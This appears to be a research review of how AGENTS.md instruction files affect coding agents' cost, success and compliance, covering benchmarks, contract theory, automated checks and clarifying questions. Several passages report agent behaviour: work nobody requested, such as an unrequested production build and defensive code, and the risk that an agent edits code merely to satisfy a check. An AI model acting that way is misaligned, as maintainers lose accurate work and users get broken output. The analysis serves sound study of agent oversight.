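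Agents given an instruction file also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. Generated files increased the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CtxBench. The paper gives the increase for developers' files as "at most 19%", but 19% is roughly the average in its figures. GPT-5.2's cost rose by 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task. With the developers' file, GPT-5.2 also used 20% more reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working out what to do.

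Repository overviews were less useful than specific instructions. Eight of the 12 developer-written files had a section describing the codebase, as did nearly all the files that Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and Qwen generated. Yet instruction files didn't meaningfully reduce the number of steps any model took before first opening or editing a file that the original developers had changed in their fix, which suggests that the overviews didn't help agents find the right files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with an instruction file. It ran several commands to find the file and then read it, sometimes more than once, although the harness had already loaded it.

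GPT-5.2's success rate didn't change significantly when the researchers removed the overview, the section on tools, or the section on testing from generated files. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that rearranging a generated file will help an agent solve more tasks.

### Why one study found savings

Lulla and colleagues gave Codex tasks based on merged pull requests that changed at most 100 lines in at most five files. A language model wrote each task's description from the merged change, and Codex attempted each task with and without the project's AGENTS.md.

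| Measure | Median without | Median with | Mean without | Mean with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 98.6 s | 70.3 s | 162.9 s | 129.9 s |
| Output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | 5,745 | 4,591 |
| Input tokens | 116,609 | 120,587 | 353,010 | 318,652 |

The median time fell by 28.6% and the median number of output tokens by 16.6%, and both differences were statistically significant. The median number of input tokens rose slightly, but the change in input tokens wasn't significant. Since input made up nearly all the tokens, a 16.6% drop in output doesn't mean a typical task became 16.6% cheaper.

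The researchers compared the output of 50 tasks with the original pull requests to check that Codex had made a real attempt, but they didn't run tests. An agent can save time by skipping work the task requires, so their results can't show whether Codex was more efficient or just did less.

Gloaguen and colleagues reported dollars, while Lulla and colleagues reported time and tokens, which explains some of the conflict between their results. But reasoning tokens normally count as output, so the two studies still seem to disagree about how much text closely related OpenAI models produce. Lulla and colleagues suggest that their agent saved time because the file described the project's structure, which left less to explore. That fits poorly with the finding that overviews didn't help agents reach the right files. Differences between the files may also explain the conflict. Lulla and colleagues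 kept only repositories whose AGENTS.md covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose, while the files in CtxBench ranged from 24 words to about 2,000.

Individual runs also vary so much that a small test can mislead. Griffiths (2026), in *Measuring AGENTS.md*, tested GitHub's Copilot agent on two tasks in one repository, with and without a 12-line file. After one run of the harder task in each condition, the file seemed to make the agent 44% slower. After five runs, the median time was about 10% lower with the file, and on the easier task it was 27% lower. In two of the five runs of the harder task without the file, the agent spent time reorienting itself or ran a production build that nobody had requested. It did neither in the runs with the file. One repository is too few to generalize from, and the test's publisher, the Agentic AI Foundation, oversees the AGENTS.md format.

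A correct line in an instruction file may save an agent very little work in any one session. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes an outdated test command in the AGENTS.md of pyflow, a tool for analyzing Python code. After the researchers corrected the command, the agent needed one call to check its work, compared with two when they removed the line.

### Failures that a file didn't fix

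Khatri investigated why instruction files don't raise agents' success rates. Claude Code and Codex worked from descriptions of real pull requests in pdm (a package manager), firebase-admin-python (a library for Google's Firebase service) and opshin (a compiler), and succeeded if their code passed the pull request's own tests. They worked without any instruction file, with the project's AGENTS.md in the prompt, or with wiki pages they could open when needed. Each combination of task, agent and setup ran three times, which gave 288 usable runs.

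| Condition | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) |
| AGENTS.md in the prompt | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Wiki pages | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

The study was too small to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. In Khatri's simulations, an experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also estimates that the effect was below 10 points for Claude and 15 for Codex, but that estimate comes from resampling the same few tasks. On most of these tasks, agents either always passed or always failed, so the file had little chance to make a difference. Tasks closer to the limit of the agents' abilities might give a different result.

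Khatri then examined four attempts that had failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge. In one opshin task, the agent built an entire optimization step but introduced a bug. In another, it knew from the code which arguments to reject but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri reran two of the near misses with both agents under all three conditions, and the project's AGENTS.md never turned a consistent failure into a success.

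This explanation fits the two opshin cases well but is less convincing for the Firebase task, where the tests required the library to renew a login token before it expired. The agent's version waited for a request to fail and then tried again. Khatri classifies this as a poor choice of architecture, but both designs are common, and a maintainer who wanted the first one could have written "Refresh tokens before they expire" in the instruction file. The existing AGENTS.md apparently didn't say this, so the failure shows only that this file didn't help. As in the CSV example, the agent may have been able to write either version and guessed wrong about which one the maintainers wanted.

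In Khatri's study, six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted had mixed results for exactly one of them. A task can therefore be informative for one agent and far too easy or hard for another, which is useful to know when designing such experiments. Khatri also suggests that this is why the earlier studies disagreed, but it can't be the reason, because Lulla and colleagues didn't measure success.

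One line did seem to change how Claude worked. The AGENTS.md for opshin warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per session without the file, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.67 times with the same text as a wiki page. Sessions were about 24% shorter in both cases where Claude had the text. The evidence is thin, because Khatri noticed the pattern only after looking at the data. The pattern also rests on five tasks, and full runs fell in three of the four that Khatri could compare. Codex showed no such reduction, and on the Firebase library Claude was 82 seconds slower with the file. Still, an agent can't get this kind of information from reading code, and it is directly relevant to deciding whether to run the full suite, which the agent does several times per session.

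No one seems to have published a similar comparison with newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which followed outdated files closely in Xu and Wu's experiment. Stronger models may need even less help finding their way around a repository. They may also be better at using a file's more specific instructions, so the results could change in either direction.

### Guidance that raised success

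The clearest gain came from files that a program had revised in response to an agent's mistakes. Shepard and Albrecht started with a general guide to each repository in SWE-bench Verified. A model then invented ten small bugs, tried to fix them using the guide, judged its own attempts and edited the guide where the guidance had been inadequate. The model repeated this process three to five times per repository. For Django, it replaced general advice, such as running the smallest relevant test, with instructions to trace particular files.

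Without a guide, Qwen3.5-35B solved 25.5% of 500 tasks, averaged over four trials. It solved 28.3% with the original guide and 33.0% with the revised one. The gain came almost entirely from an increase in patches that the benchmark could run, from 41.7% to 56.2% of tasks. The share of those patches that solved the issue stayed at around 59%. Shepard and Albrecht think the guide helped the agent find the right file, but they didn't test a version without the file names. The agent could see only 16,000 tokens of text at a time, far less than current agents, so it may have needed a guide more than most.

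The benefit didn't carry over to Nemotron, a model of similar size from NVIDIA. It solved 28.4% of the tasks without a guide and 27.0% with a guide revised for it in the same way. With Qwen's guide it solved only 13.2%, because it often wrote about what it would do instead of running commands.

Research on skill files, which agents use only for certain kinds of task, has produced similarly mixed results. In *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), 92 of 98 public skills had no significant effect on software tasks, and the average pass rate rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. The few helpful skills supplied a procedure the agent would otherwise have left out. Harmful skills led the agent to copy their templates even when the templates contradicted the task.

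Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, found that web development skills lowered success by 1.3% to 4.2%, depending on the model, and raised token costs by 72% to 394%. For some models, an irrelevant text of the same length lowered success nearly as much, so most of the harm came from the extra text rather than the advice. By contrast, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% in *SkillsBench* (2026), which covers many fields besides software. One likely reason for the difference is that a repository already contains much of what a coding agent needs, while specialist procedures in other fields may not be written down anywhere the agent can look.

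### What passing tests leaves out

Suppose two agents add the CSV export. One follows `app/exports/orders.py`, uses the shared logging helper and puts its tests in `tests/exports/`. The other writes its own logging code, handles errors differently and adds no tests. If both produce the right CSV file, they get the same score on hidden tests. An instruction file could therefore cause all these differences without changing the success rate. The Flask experiment relied on this property of tests.

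The way Gloaguen and colleagues built CtxBench makes it especially unsuited to measuring implicit intent:

1. They kept only pull requests whose behavior a test could check.
2. An agent rewrote each request as a detailed description, including the exact wording of any message the program should print.
3. An agent wrote tests that any solution matching the description should pass.
4. The researchers loosened the tests for 25 of the 138 tasks where these still demanded something the description hadn't specified. In one opshin task, for example, they removed the requirement for a particular error message.

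These steps make the benchmark fairer, because an agent shouldn't fail for being unable to guess a message. But they also fill most of the gaps in the specification before the agent starts work. An instruction file can't supply missing intent if the request already contains everything the tests check.

That gap seems to matter a lot. To check their method, the researchers rewrote the descriptions in SWE-bench Lite in the same way and ran two models without instruction files. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. No instruction file in the study improved results by nearly as much. The agent that rewrote the descriptions had seen the correct solution, so it may have included some hints despite being told not to reveal it. Even so, specific information about the task probably helps an agent pass tests much more than general information about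 the project does.

Benchmarks that check more than whether code works find many failures that functional tests miss. *SWE-Gate* (2026) pairs each bug with an additional constraint that has its own tests. Four models produced 644 patches that fixed the bug, and 221 of these (34.3%) broke the constraint. In *sudo L7* (2026), which compares agents with senior engineers, more than half of the criteria an agent must meet are about something other than working code, such as whether it pointed out a risk. The strongest agents passed only about half of their attempts. The list of policies that Truong and colleagues gave their agents would also have appeared to have no effect if they had measured only resolved issues.

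The extra cost of instruction files is also easier to justify when tests aren't the only measure. Removing the testing section from generated files cut GPT-5.2's cost on CtxBench by about a fifth, from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, with no significant change in success. The section wasted money if only hidden tests matter, but a maintainer who asks agents to run the test suite before finishing may think it worth ten cents to have a change tested before someone reviews it. This argument is stronger for developers' files than for generated ones, whose instructions are a model's guess about what the maintainers want.

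Tests can also miss benefits unrelated to rules. In Griffiths' easier task, the changes were 26% smaller with the file, which Griffiths attributes to a line telling the agent to keep to the task. Without the file, the agent added defensive code that nobody asked for. A reviewer would have to read that code and decide whether to keep it, but it wouldn't make any test fail.

In a better experiment, maintainers would compare pairs of changes, one made by an agent with their instruction file and one made without it, and choose which they would rather merge. METR's blind reviews show that this is feasible, but METR didn't vary the file. The experiment would need many tasks, since maintainers are inconsistent too, and it would cost far more than running a test suite.

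## Whether writing intent down closes the specification gap or moves it

A maintainer who writes a preference in an instruction file no longer has to repeat it in every request. But someone still has to know the preference and foresee that it will matter. Agents have to interpret the text, and the team has to decide which rule wins when two conflict and update the file when the project changes. Some specification gap therefore always remains, but it is often smaller, and it moves from the request to the file, where colleagues can inspect it.

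### One rule and a case its author didn't foresee

Suppose the AGENTS.md for the CSV application contains the line "All errors go through the central handler". The handler catches any error an endpoint raises, logs it, and sends the client a short message with an error status. When the author wrote the line, every endpoint prepared its whole reply before sending anything, so the rule suited all of them.

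The table of users has since grown, so an agent writes the new export to stream each row as the database supplies it, instead of holding every user in memory. The server sends a success status (200), then the rows. After 40,000 rows, the database connection fails. The export raises an error, as the rule requires, but the handler can no longer change the status or send a separate error message. Depending on the framework, the user gets a failed download or a file that stops at row 40,000 and looks complete.

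The agent could have written the whole file to disk before sending any of it, but users would have had to wait. It could also have caught and logged the error inside the export, then ended the file with a line marking it as incomplete. That would break the rule as written and might confuse a program that reads the file. The better choice depends on who uses the export and what for, which the rule doesn't cover.

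The author can add "except after a response has started streaming", but that settles only one case. A nightly job that emails the same export has no client waiting for a reply, so it's unclear whether the rule applies to it. The file might also forbid personal data in the logs. If the database's error message includes the email address from the failed row, logging it breaks that rule, and the author has to state which rule takes priority. If the team later switches to the framework's own error handling, the error-handling rule and its exception both become outdated.

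The existing code probably wouldn't help either. In the open-source repositories that Zhu and colleagues tested, agents handled errors the way neighboring endpoints did, and here the neighbors use the pattern that fails.

### Knowledge that stays with people

Peter Naur explained why documents leave so much out in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, not its text. He called this understanding a theory. A programmer who has it can explain how each part relates to the world, justify why the part is the way it is, and see how to fit in a change.

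To change a program well, a programmer has to recognize how the new demand resembles those the program already meets. Naur held that no set of criteria can capture this kind of resemblance, any more than it can capture the resemblance between two faces. Adding rules doesn't solve the problem, because people would need further rules to apply them, without end. In the CSV example, someone has to judge whether a streaming export is enough like the other endpoints for the rule to make sense, and that requires knowing what the handler is for.

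In Naur's main example, group A had built a compiler and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, extensive design documents and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, it still proposed additions that made no use of the compiler's existing structure and would have destroyed its simplicity. Group A spotted these cases immediately and suggested simple solutions within that structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but these programmers had made it ineffective with their additions.

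Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone. If he is right, an agent that starts each session with only the repository is worse off than group B. But his example doesn't establish that conclusion, because the documents had discussed the facilities that group B overlooked. The example shows that capable people failed to use what others had written, not that the knowledge couldn't be written down.

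The regress of rules is also a weaker objection to language models than it seems, because a model has learned from a vast number of programs and might notice the problem with streaming without a rule about it. But it can't learn from those programs who uses this particular export. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes instruction files as encoding tacit knowledge, which people use without stating, but the files contain only the part that somebody managed to state.

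Economists and legal scholars explain gaps in contracts similarly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their explanation to reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behavior during training. A complete contract would specify what each party should do in every possible circumstance. Real contracts fall short because people can't foresee everything, careful drafting takes time, and a court couldn't verify some of the conditions. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for a fixed price doesn't specify what happens if the peas are rotten. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a third party decide once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward functions will be incomplete for much the same reasons, which seem to apply equally well to a maintainer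 writing an AGENTS.md.

Incomplete contracts still work because they come with implied terms. In one of the paper's examples, a worker is paid for each box carried across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it, knowing that other people would object to a broken vase. If the boxes held medical equipment that patients urgently needed, though, breaking the vase might be fine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would object to, rather than be given a fixed list of its values.

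A project's conventions work somewhat like implied terms in a contract, and an agent that copies nearby code uses them to fill gaps in its instructions. But code mostly shows what developers did, not what maintainers would reject. Objections are more likely to appear in code reviews and users' corrections, which some newer methods derive rules from.

### What a written rule still gains

The rule about the central handler fails for one streaming export, but it may be correct for hundreds of ordinary endpoints. The argument that writing intent down only moves the specification gap is based on the questions that remain, not on the ones the rule has settled. People keep signing incomplete contracts because those also settle many questions, even though they leave others open.

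If the gap moves into a shared file, the team also has a better chance of noticing it. When five developers each explain error handling to their own agents in chat, their explanations may differ and nobody will notice. A line in a shared file can go through review first, so a colleague who knows about the nightly export has a chance to object. Version control then records who changed the line and when. If the code later departs from the line, the team can see the disagreement and correct one or the other.

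These benefits depend on someone reviewing the file. Many instruction files aren't updated as their projects change, and in Xu and Wu's experiment Codex hardly ever reported a conflict between file and code unless an instruction told it to. Unlike a mistake in one developer's chat, a mistake in the file also affects every session that loads it.

### When a line pays for itself

A simple calculation shows what decides whether a line is worth adding. It is an illustration with invented costs, not a measurement. Over $n$ sessions, the net gain from a line is

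$$n\,q\,(a_1 - a_0)\,L - (w + n\,r)$$

Here $q$ is the share of sessions in which the rule applies, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ are agents' compliance rates without and with the line. $L$ is the cost of one violation, $w$ is the cost of writing and maintaining the line, and $r$ is the cost of loading it in one session.

Suppose a project has 500 sessions a year, and we convert everything to minutes of a developer's time. A typical violation takes 20 minutes, because a reviewer has to notice it and someone has to get it fixed. Writing and maintaining the line takes 100 minutes, and loading it uses the equivalent of 0.05 minutes (three seconds) per session. The total for the line is then 100 + 500 × 0.05 = 125 minutes.

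| Situation | $q$ | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $L$ | Gain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful rule | 20% | 60% | 90% | 20 | 600 | 475 |
| Agents mostly comply anyway | 20% | 95% | 97% | 20 | 40 | −85 |
| Rule rarely applies | 0.2% | 60% | 90% | 20 | 6 | −119 |
| Rule rarely applies, but violations are severe | 0.2% | 60% | 90% | 48,000 | 14,400 | 14,275 |
| Outdated rule | 20% | 90% | 10% | 20 | −1,600 | −1,725 |

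After 87 sessions, the useful rule has saved as much effort as it took to write. The improvement of 30 percentage points is invented, but it isn't far from the 23-point rise in compliance that written rules produced in *TellOnce*.

The rule that rarely applies gains 0.012 minutes per session but loses 0.05 to loading, so it would lose time however many sessions the project had. The loss from loading has two sources. van der Lee (2026), in *How to write an AGENTS.md that coding agents actually follow*, points out that users pay for every line in every session. dos Santos and colleagues warn that rarely used rules may distract agents from more important ones, and suggest moving such rules to skill files. But a rarely used rule can still be worth loading every time. For example, the fourth row might be a rule against exporting password hashes, and the team could lose 100 working days to a single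 violation.

In the last row, the team has changed its practice, and compliance now means doing what the team currently wants. Agents mostly copy the new code without the line, but about nine in ten follow the old rule when the line is present, as in the experiment with outdated files. If the line was correct for the first 400 sessions and outdated for the other 100, the net gain is only 35 minutes. Beyond about 108 outdated sessions, the team would have been better off without the line.

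The calculation treats the lines as independent, which is doubtful if adding lines makes an agent less likely to follow each one. It also treats $a_0$ as fixed, although a successful rule should raise it. As agents follow the rule about the central handler, more of the project's endpoints will use the handler, and later agents would probably copy them without being told. The team might then be able to delete the line, which would also remove the risk of it becoming stale. This wouldn't work for a rule such as "run the full test suite before committing", which leaves no example in the code.

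### Checks that don't rely on the agent's attention

An agent can overlook a written instruction or give it too little weight, but a linter or a hook doesn't depend on the agent's attention. As *YUL* (2026) explains, a hook can block a command before it runs. The model then receives the hook's message instead of the command's result and can try again.

Writing such checks takes work, so Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, built a system that generates them from an instruction file. For each rule, ContextCov works as follows:

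1. It keeps the headings above the rule, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" doesn't also apply to the frontend.
2. A language model rewrites the rule as a statement that makes sense by itself.
3. A model decides what kind of check the rule needs and generates it. The check may intercept commands, search the code for a pattern, or examine which modules depend on which.
4. If a rule requires judgment, such as one against using another component's storage, a language model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

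Sharma tested this on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using instruction files that a model had written from each project's documentation and settings. GPT-5.2 produced patches without violations in 67.0% of tasks when it had only the file, 88.3% when it also got feedback from ContextCov's checks, and only 50.3% when the feedback came from a language model that reviewed each patch against the file. The agent also resolved more issues with ContextCov's checks than without them (172 compared with 159).

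The compliance figures are biased toward ContextCov because the same checks that gave the agent feedback also scored the final patches. When people reviewed a sample of the violations the checks had flagged in existing code, only about 83% were genuine, so an agent can raise its score by satisfying a mistaken check. The language model that had reviewed patches in the other condition also judged the final patches, and it found about 30% free of violations both with and without ContextCov. That reviewer may be unreliable too, but its verdicts don't confirm that ContextCov improved compliance.

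Checks mainly help with rules that agents know but don't follow. Sharma leaves out rules that are missing or too vague, because no system can enforce them without learning more about what the author wanted. Voria and colleagues also found that many written instructions can't be checked from a commit. When a rule is merely ambiguous, ContextCov interprets it strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers everywhere in the project, even if the author meant only one folder.

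A strict check that endpoints use the central error handler would flag any endpoint that handles its own errors, including a streaming export that does so for good reason. Sharma argues that such false alarms are useful because they prompt maintainers to write down the exception. That works if a maintainer sees the alarm, but an agent working alone may change the export until the check passes, and users would get truncated files again.

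Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an example from contract theory in which paying teachers according to test scores encourages them to neglect whatever the tests don't measure. Checks could similarly draw an agent's effort toward the rules that a program can verify. Sharma's results give no sign that this made the agent's patches less correct, but the experiment didn't measure compliance with rules that have no check.

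### Reasons recorded with the decision

Suppose the line about errors continued "so that we log every failure once and clients always get the same error format". An agent writing the streaming export could then see that the export can still log the failure itself, but can't send the client the usual error format because the reply has already started. A stated reason helps an agent apply a rule to a case its author didn't foresee.

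Software teams can already record intent in architecture decision records, which are short files that describe a decision, its context and its consequences. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), about half of the repositories that use such records have only one to five.

*Lore* (2026) adds that these records usually cover large choices, such as which database to use, rather than why one function handles errors the way it does. Because they are separate files, they also go out of date. *Lore* proposes putting the reasons in commit messages, which stay attached to the change they explain. A message stays accurate about why a developer made the change, but the reason may no longer apply. For example, an old message will still give a standard error format as the reason after the only client that needed that format has been retired.

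The evidence that recorded reasons help agents is thin. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an experiment in which an architecture document improved how well a model's code matched the intended design, and cautions that such guidance helps only if it is right. But that document described the design rather than the reasons for it. In Tsuchida and colleagues' experiment, adding a reason had mixed effects, but the tasks were ordinary cases where the rule plainly applied. A better test would give agents the same rule with and without its reason, then set them a task like the streaming export.

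Someone also has to supply the reasons for decisions. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a focus group of practitioners reported using AI to write decision records but insisted on human judgment for the reasons behind the decisions. That is sensible, because a model that sees only the code can invent a plausible reason that nobody had, and a later agent would have no way to tell that it was invented.

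### Rules learned from corrections and reviews

A maintainer who didn't foresee the streaming export will probably notice the problem in review, or when a user complains. Several systems turn the resulting corrections into rules, so nobody has to anticipate the problems. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), a company with more than 35 services expanded its rules for agents from 5 to 18 in this way, and reports that no kind of error covered by a rule happened again. This result leaves out any mistake that reviewers hadn't yet noticed.

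Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, describe Kleene, a review system at the Japanese company GA technologies, in more detail. Kleene collects comments that people made on past changes, then has a model review each change without seeing the comments. If the model makes the same point as a comment, Kleene discards that comment. This sensibly removes rules like the one in the second row of the table, which agents mostly follow anyway. Language models turn the remaining comments into rules, and an AI reviewer applies them to later changes.

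Developers can't easily tell in advance which rules will be useful. Over 65 days, 464 rules had at least one chance to apply:

| Outcome | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reviewer named the rule in a comment | 259 | 55.8% |
| Kleene didn't withhold the comment | 195 | 42.0% |
| A change to the code followed | 94 | 20.3% |

The researchers also tried to predict which rules would be useful, using only information available when the rules were deployed. The top-ranked half contained 53.8% of the rules that later produced a comment Kleene didn't withhold, compared with 49.2% for a random half, a difference that could be chance. In the calculation above, $q$ is largely unknown when a team adds a rule. Deleting unused rules later would help, but by the end of the study the company had removed only 37 of the 544 rules it had deployed.

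The rules also contained things the reviewers had never written. Asada and colleagues examined 56 clauses from 12 rules that later comments cited as their reason. Only 2 clauses were explicit in the original review. Another 38 added conditions to something a reviewer had written, and the researchers found no counterpart for the other 16.

In one case, a reviewer suggested a minimum and maximum length for a list of IDs. When the model extracted a rule from this comment, it added that without a limit, queries, loops and external calls would grow with the list. Two months later, Kleene cited the rule to object to an error notification inside a loop, and according to its records, the code was then fixed. The advice may well have been good, but it was the model's extension of the reviewer's point. A team that treats extracted rules as its own intent should have someone approve them first.

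The AI reviewer considered context when applying its rules, so it could make exceptions that a strict check would miss. One rule was to move repeated code into a shared definition. In a later comment, the reviewer noted that this rule applied but requested no change, because the team had already recorded the duplication as an open issue.

TellOnce derives rules from what users say to their agents. When a user corrects an agent, the system determines whether the correction should last beyond the current task, which projects it covers and any exceptions. If the meaning remains unclear, the rule stays inactive. Where possible, TellOnce also creates a check and prompts the agent to revise work that fails it.

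Most of the benefit seems to come from the checks. In the test where giving the agent all the rules as text raised compliance to 55.0%, giving it only the relevant ones did no better (54.0%). More precisely scoped rules with checks raised compliance to 70.1%. That test covered only 29 preferences, all from one user. In a larger test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Luna violated preferences in 49.8% of rounds with the relevant rules as text and in 34.7% with the full system. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 84.7% and 68.8%.

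TellOnce can revise a rule after later feedback, but it removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it. A preference the user has quietly dropped therefore stays in force until it causes a mistake the user notices. When an agent learns from corrections, users don't have to foresee problems, but at least one person has to experience each problem first. That is acceptable for a naming convention but not for a leak of customers' data.

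### Agents that ask

An agent that recognizes the problem with the streaming export could ask, "If the download fails halfway, should users get a partial file with a warning, or nothing?" This is like leaving a contract incomplete on purpose because the parties expect to settle the details later. The maintainer doesn't have to foresee the question as long as the agent notices it.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents ask questions before they build software. Its 100 tasks come from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and questioned a simulated client that knew the full requirements. It then wrote the software without further help. In a separate run from the same conversation, it answered about five questions on what the client wanted, to test how well it had understood the replies.

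GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5% on the questions and writing software that passed every test in 67 of the 100 tasks. Across nine models, those that understood the requirements better also wrote better software (a correlation of 0.89). This doesn't show that asking improved the software, since a more capable model would probably do better at both. The results do show that a model can get an answer without understanding it, since even GPT-6 Astra gave incomplete or wrong answers about requirements it had just had the chance to clarify.

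Asking was easier in the experiment than it would be in most repositories. The instructions told agents to clarify critical details, so they didn't have to decide whether a question was worth the interruption. A second model checked every reply for accuracy before the agent saw it. The simulated client also had an answer to every question, whereas the maintainers of the CSV application may never have considered what should happen when a download fails. In that case, the question would prompt them to form a preference, which the agent couldn't have found by searching the repository because it didn't exist yet.

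An agent that asks questions only at the start of a real project could also miss requirements that come up later. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, on average, 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the recorded period, and the rest came up later. In the CSV example, the agent might discover the problem only when it tests the export on a large table, and by then the user may have left the agent to run overnight.

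An answer given in chat also helps only that session unless someone saves it. If the maintainers decide that users should get a partial file with a warning, the next agent to write a streaming export will have to ask again, find the first export and copy it, or read the decision in AGENTS.md. Recording the decision there adds a line that someone will have to keep up to date.
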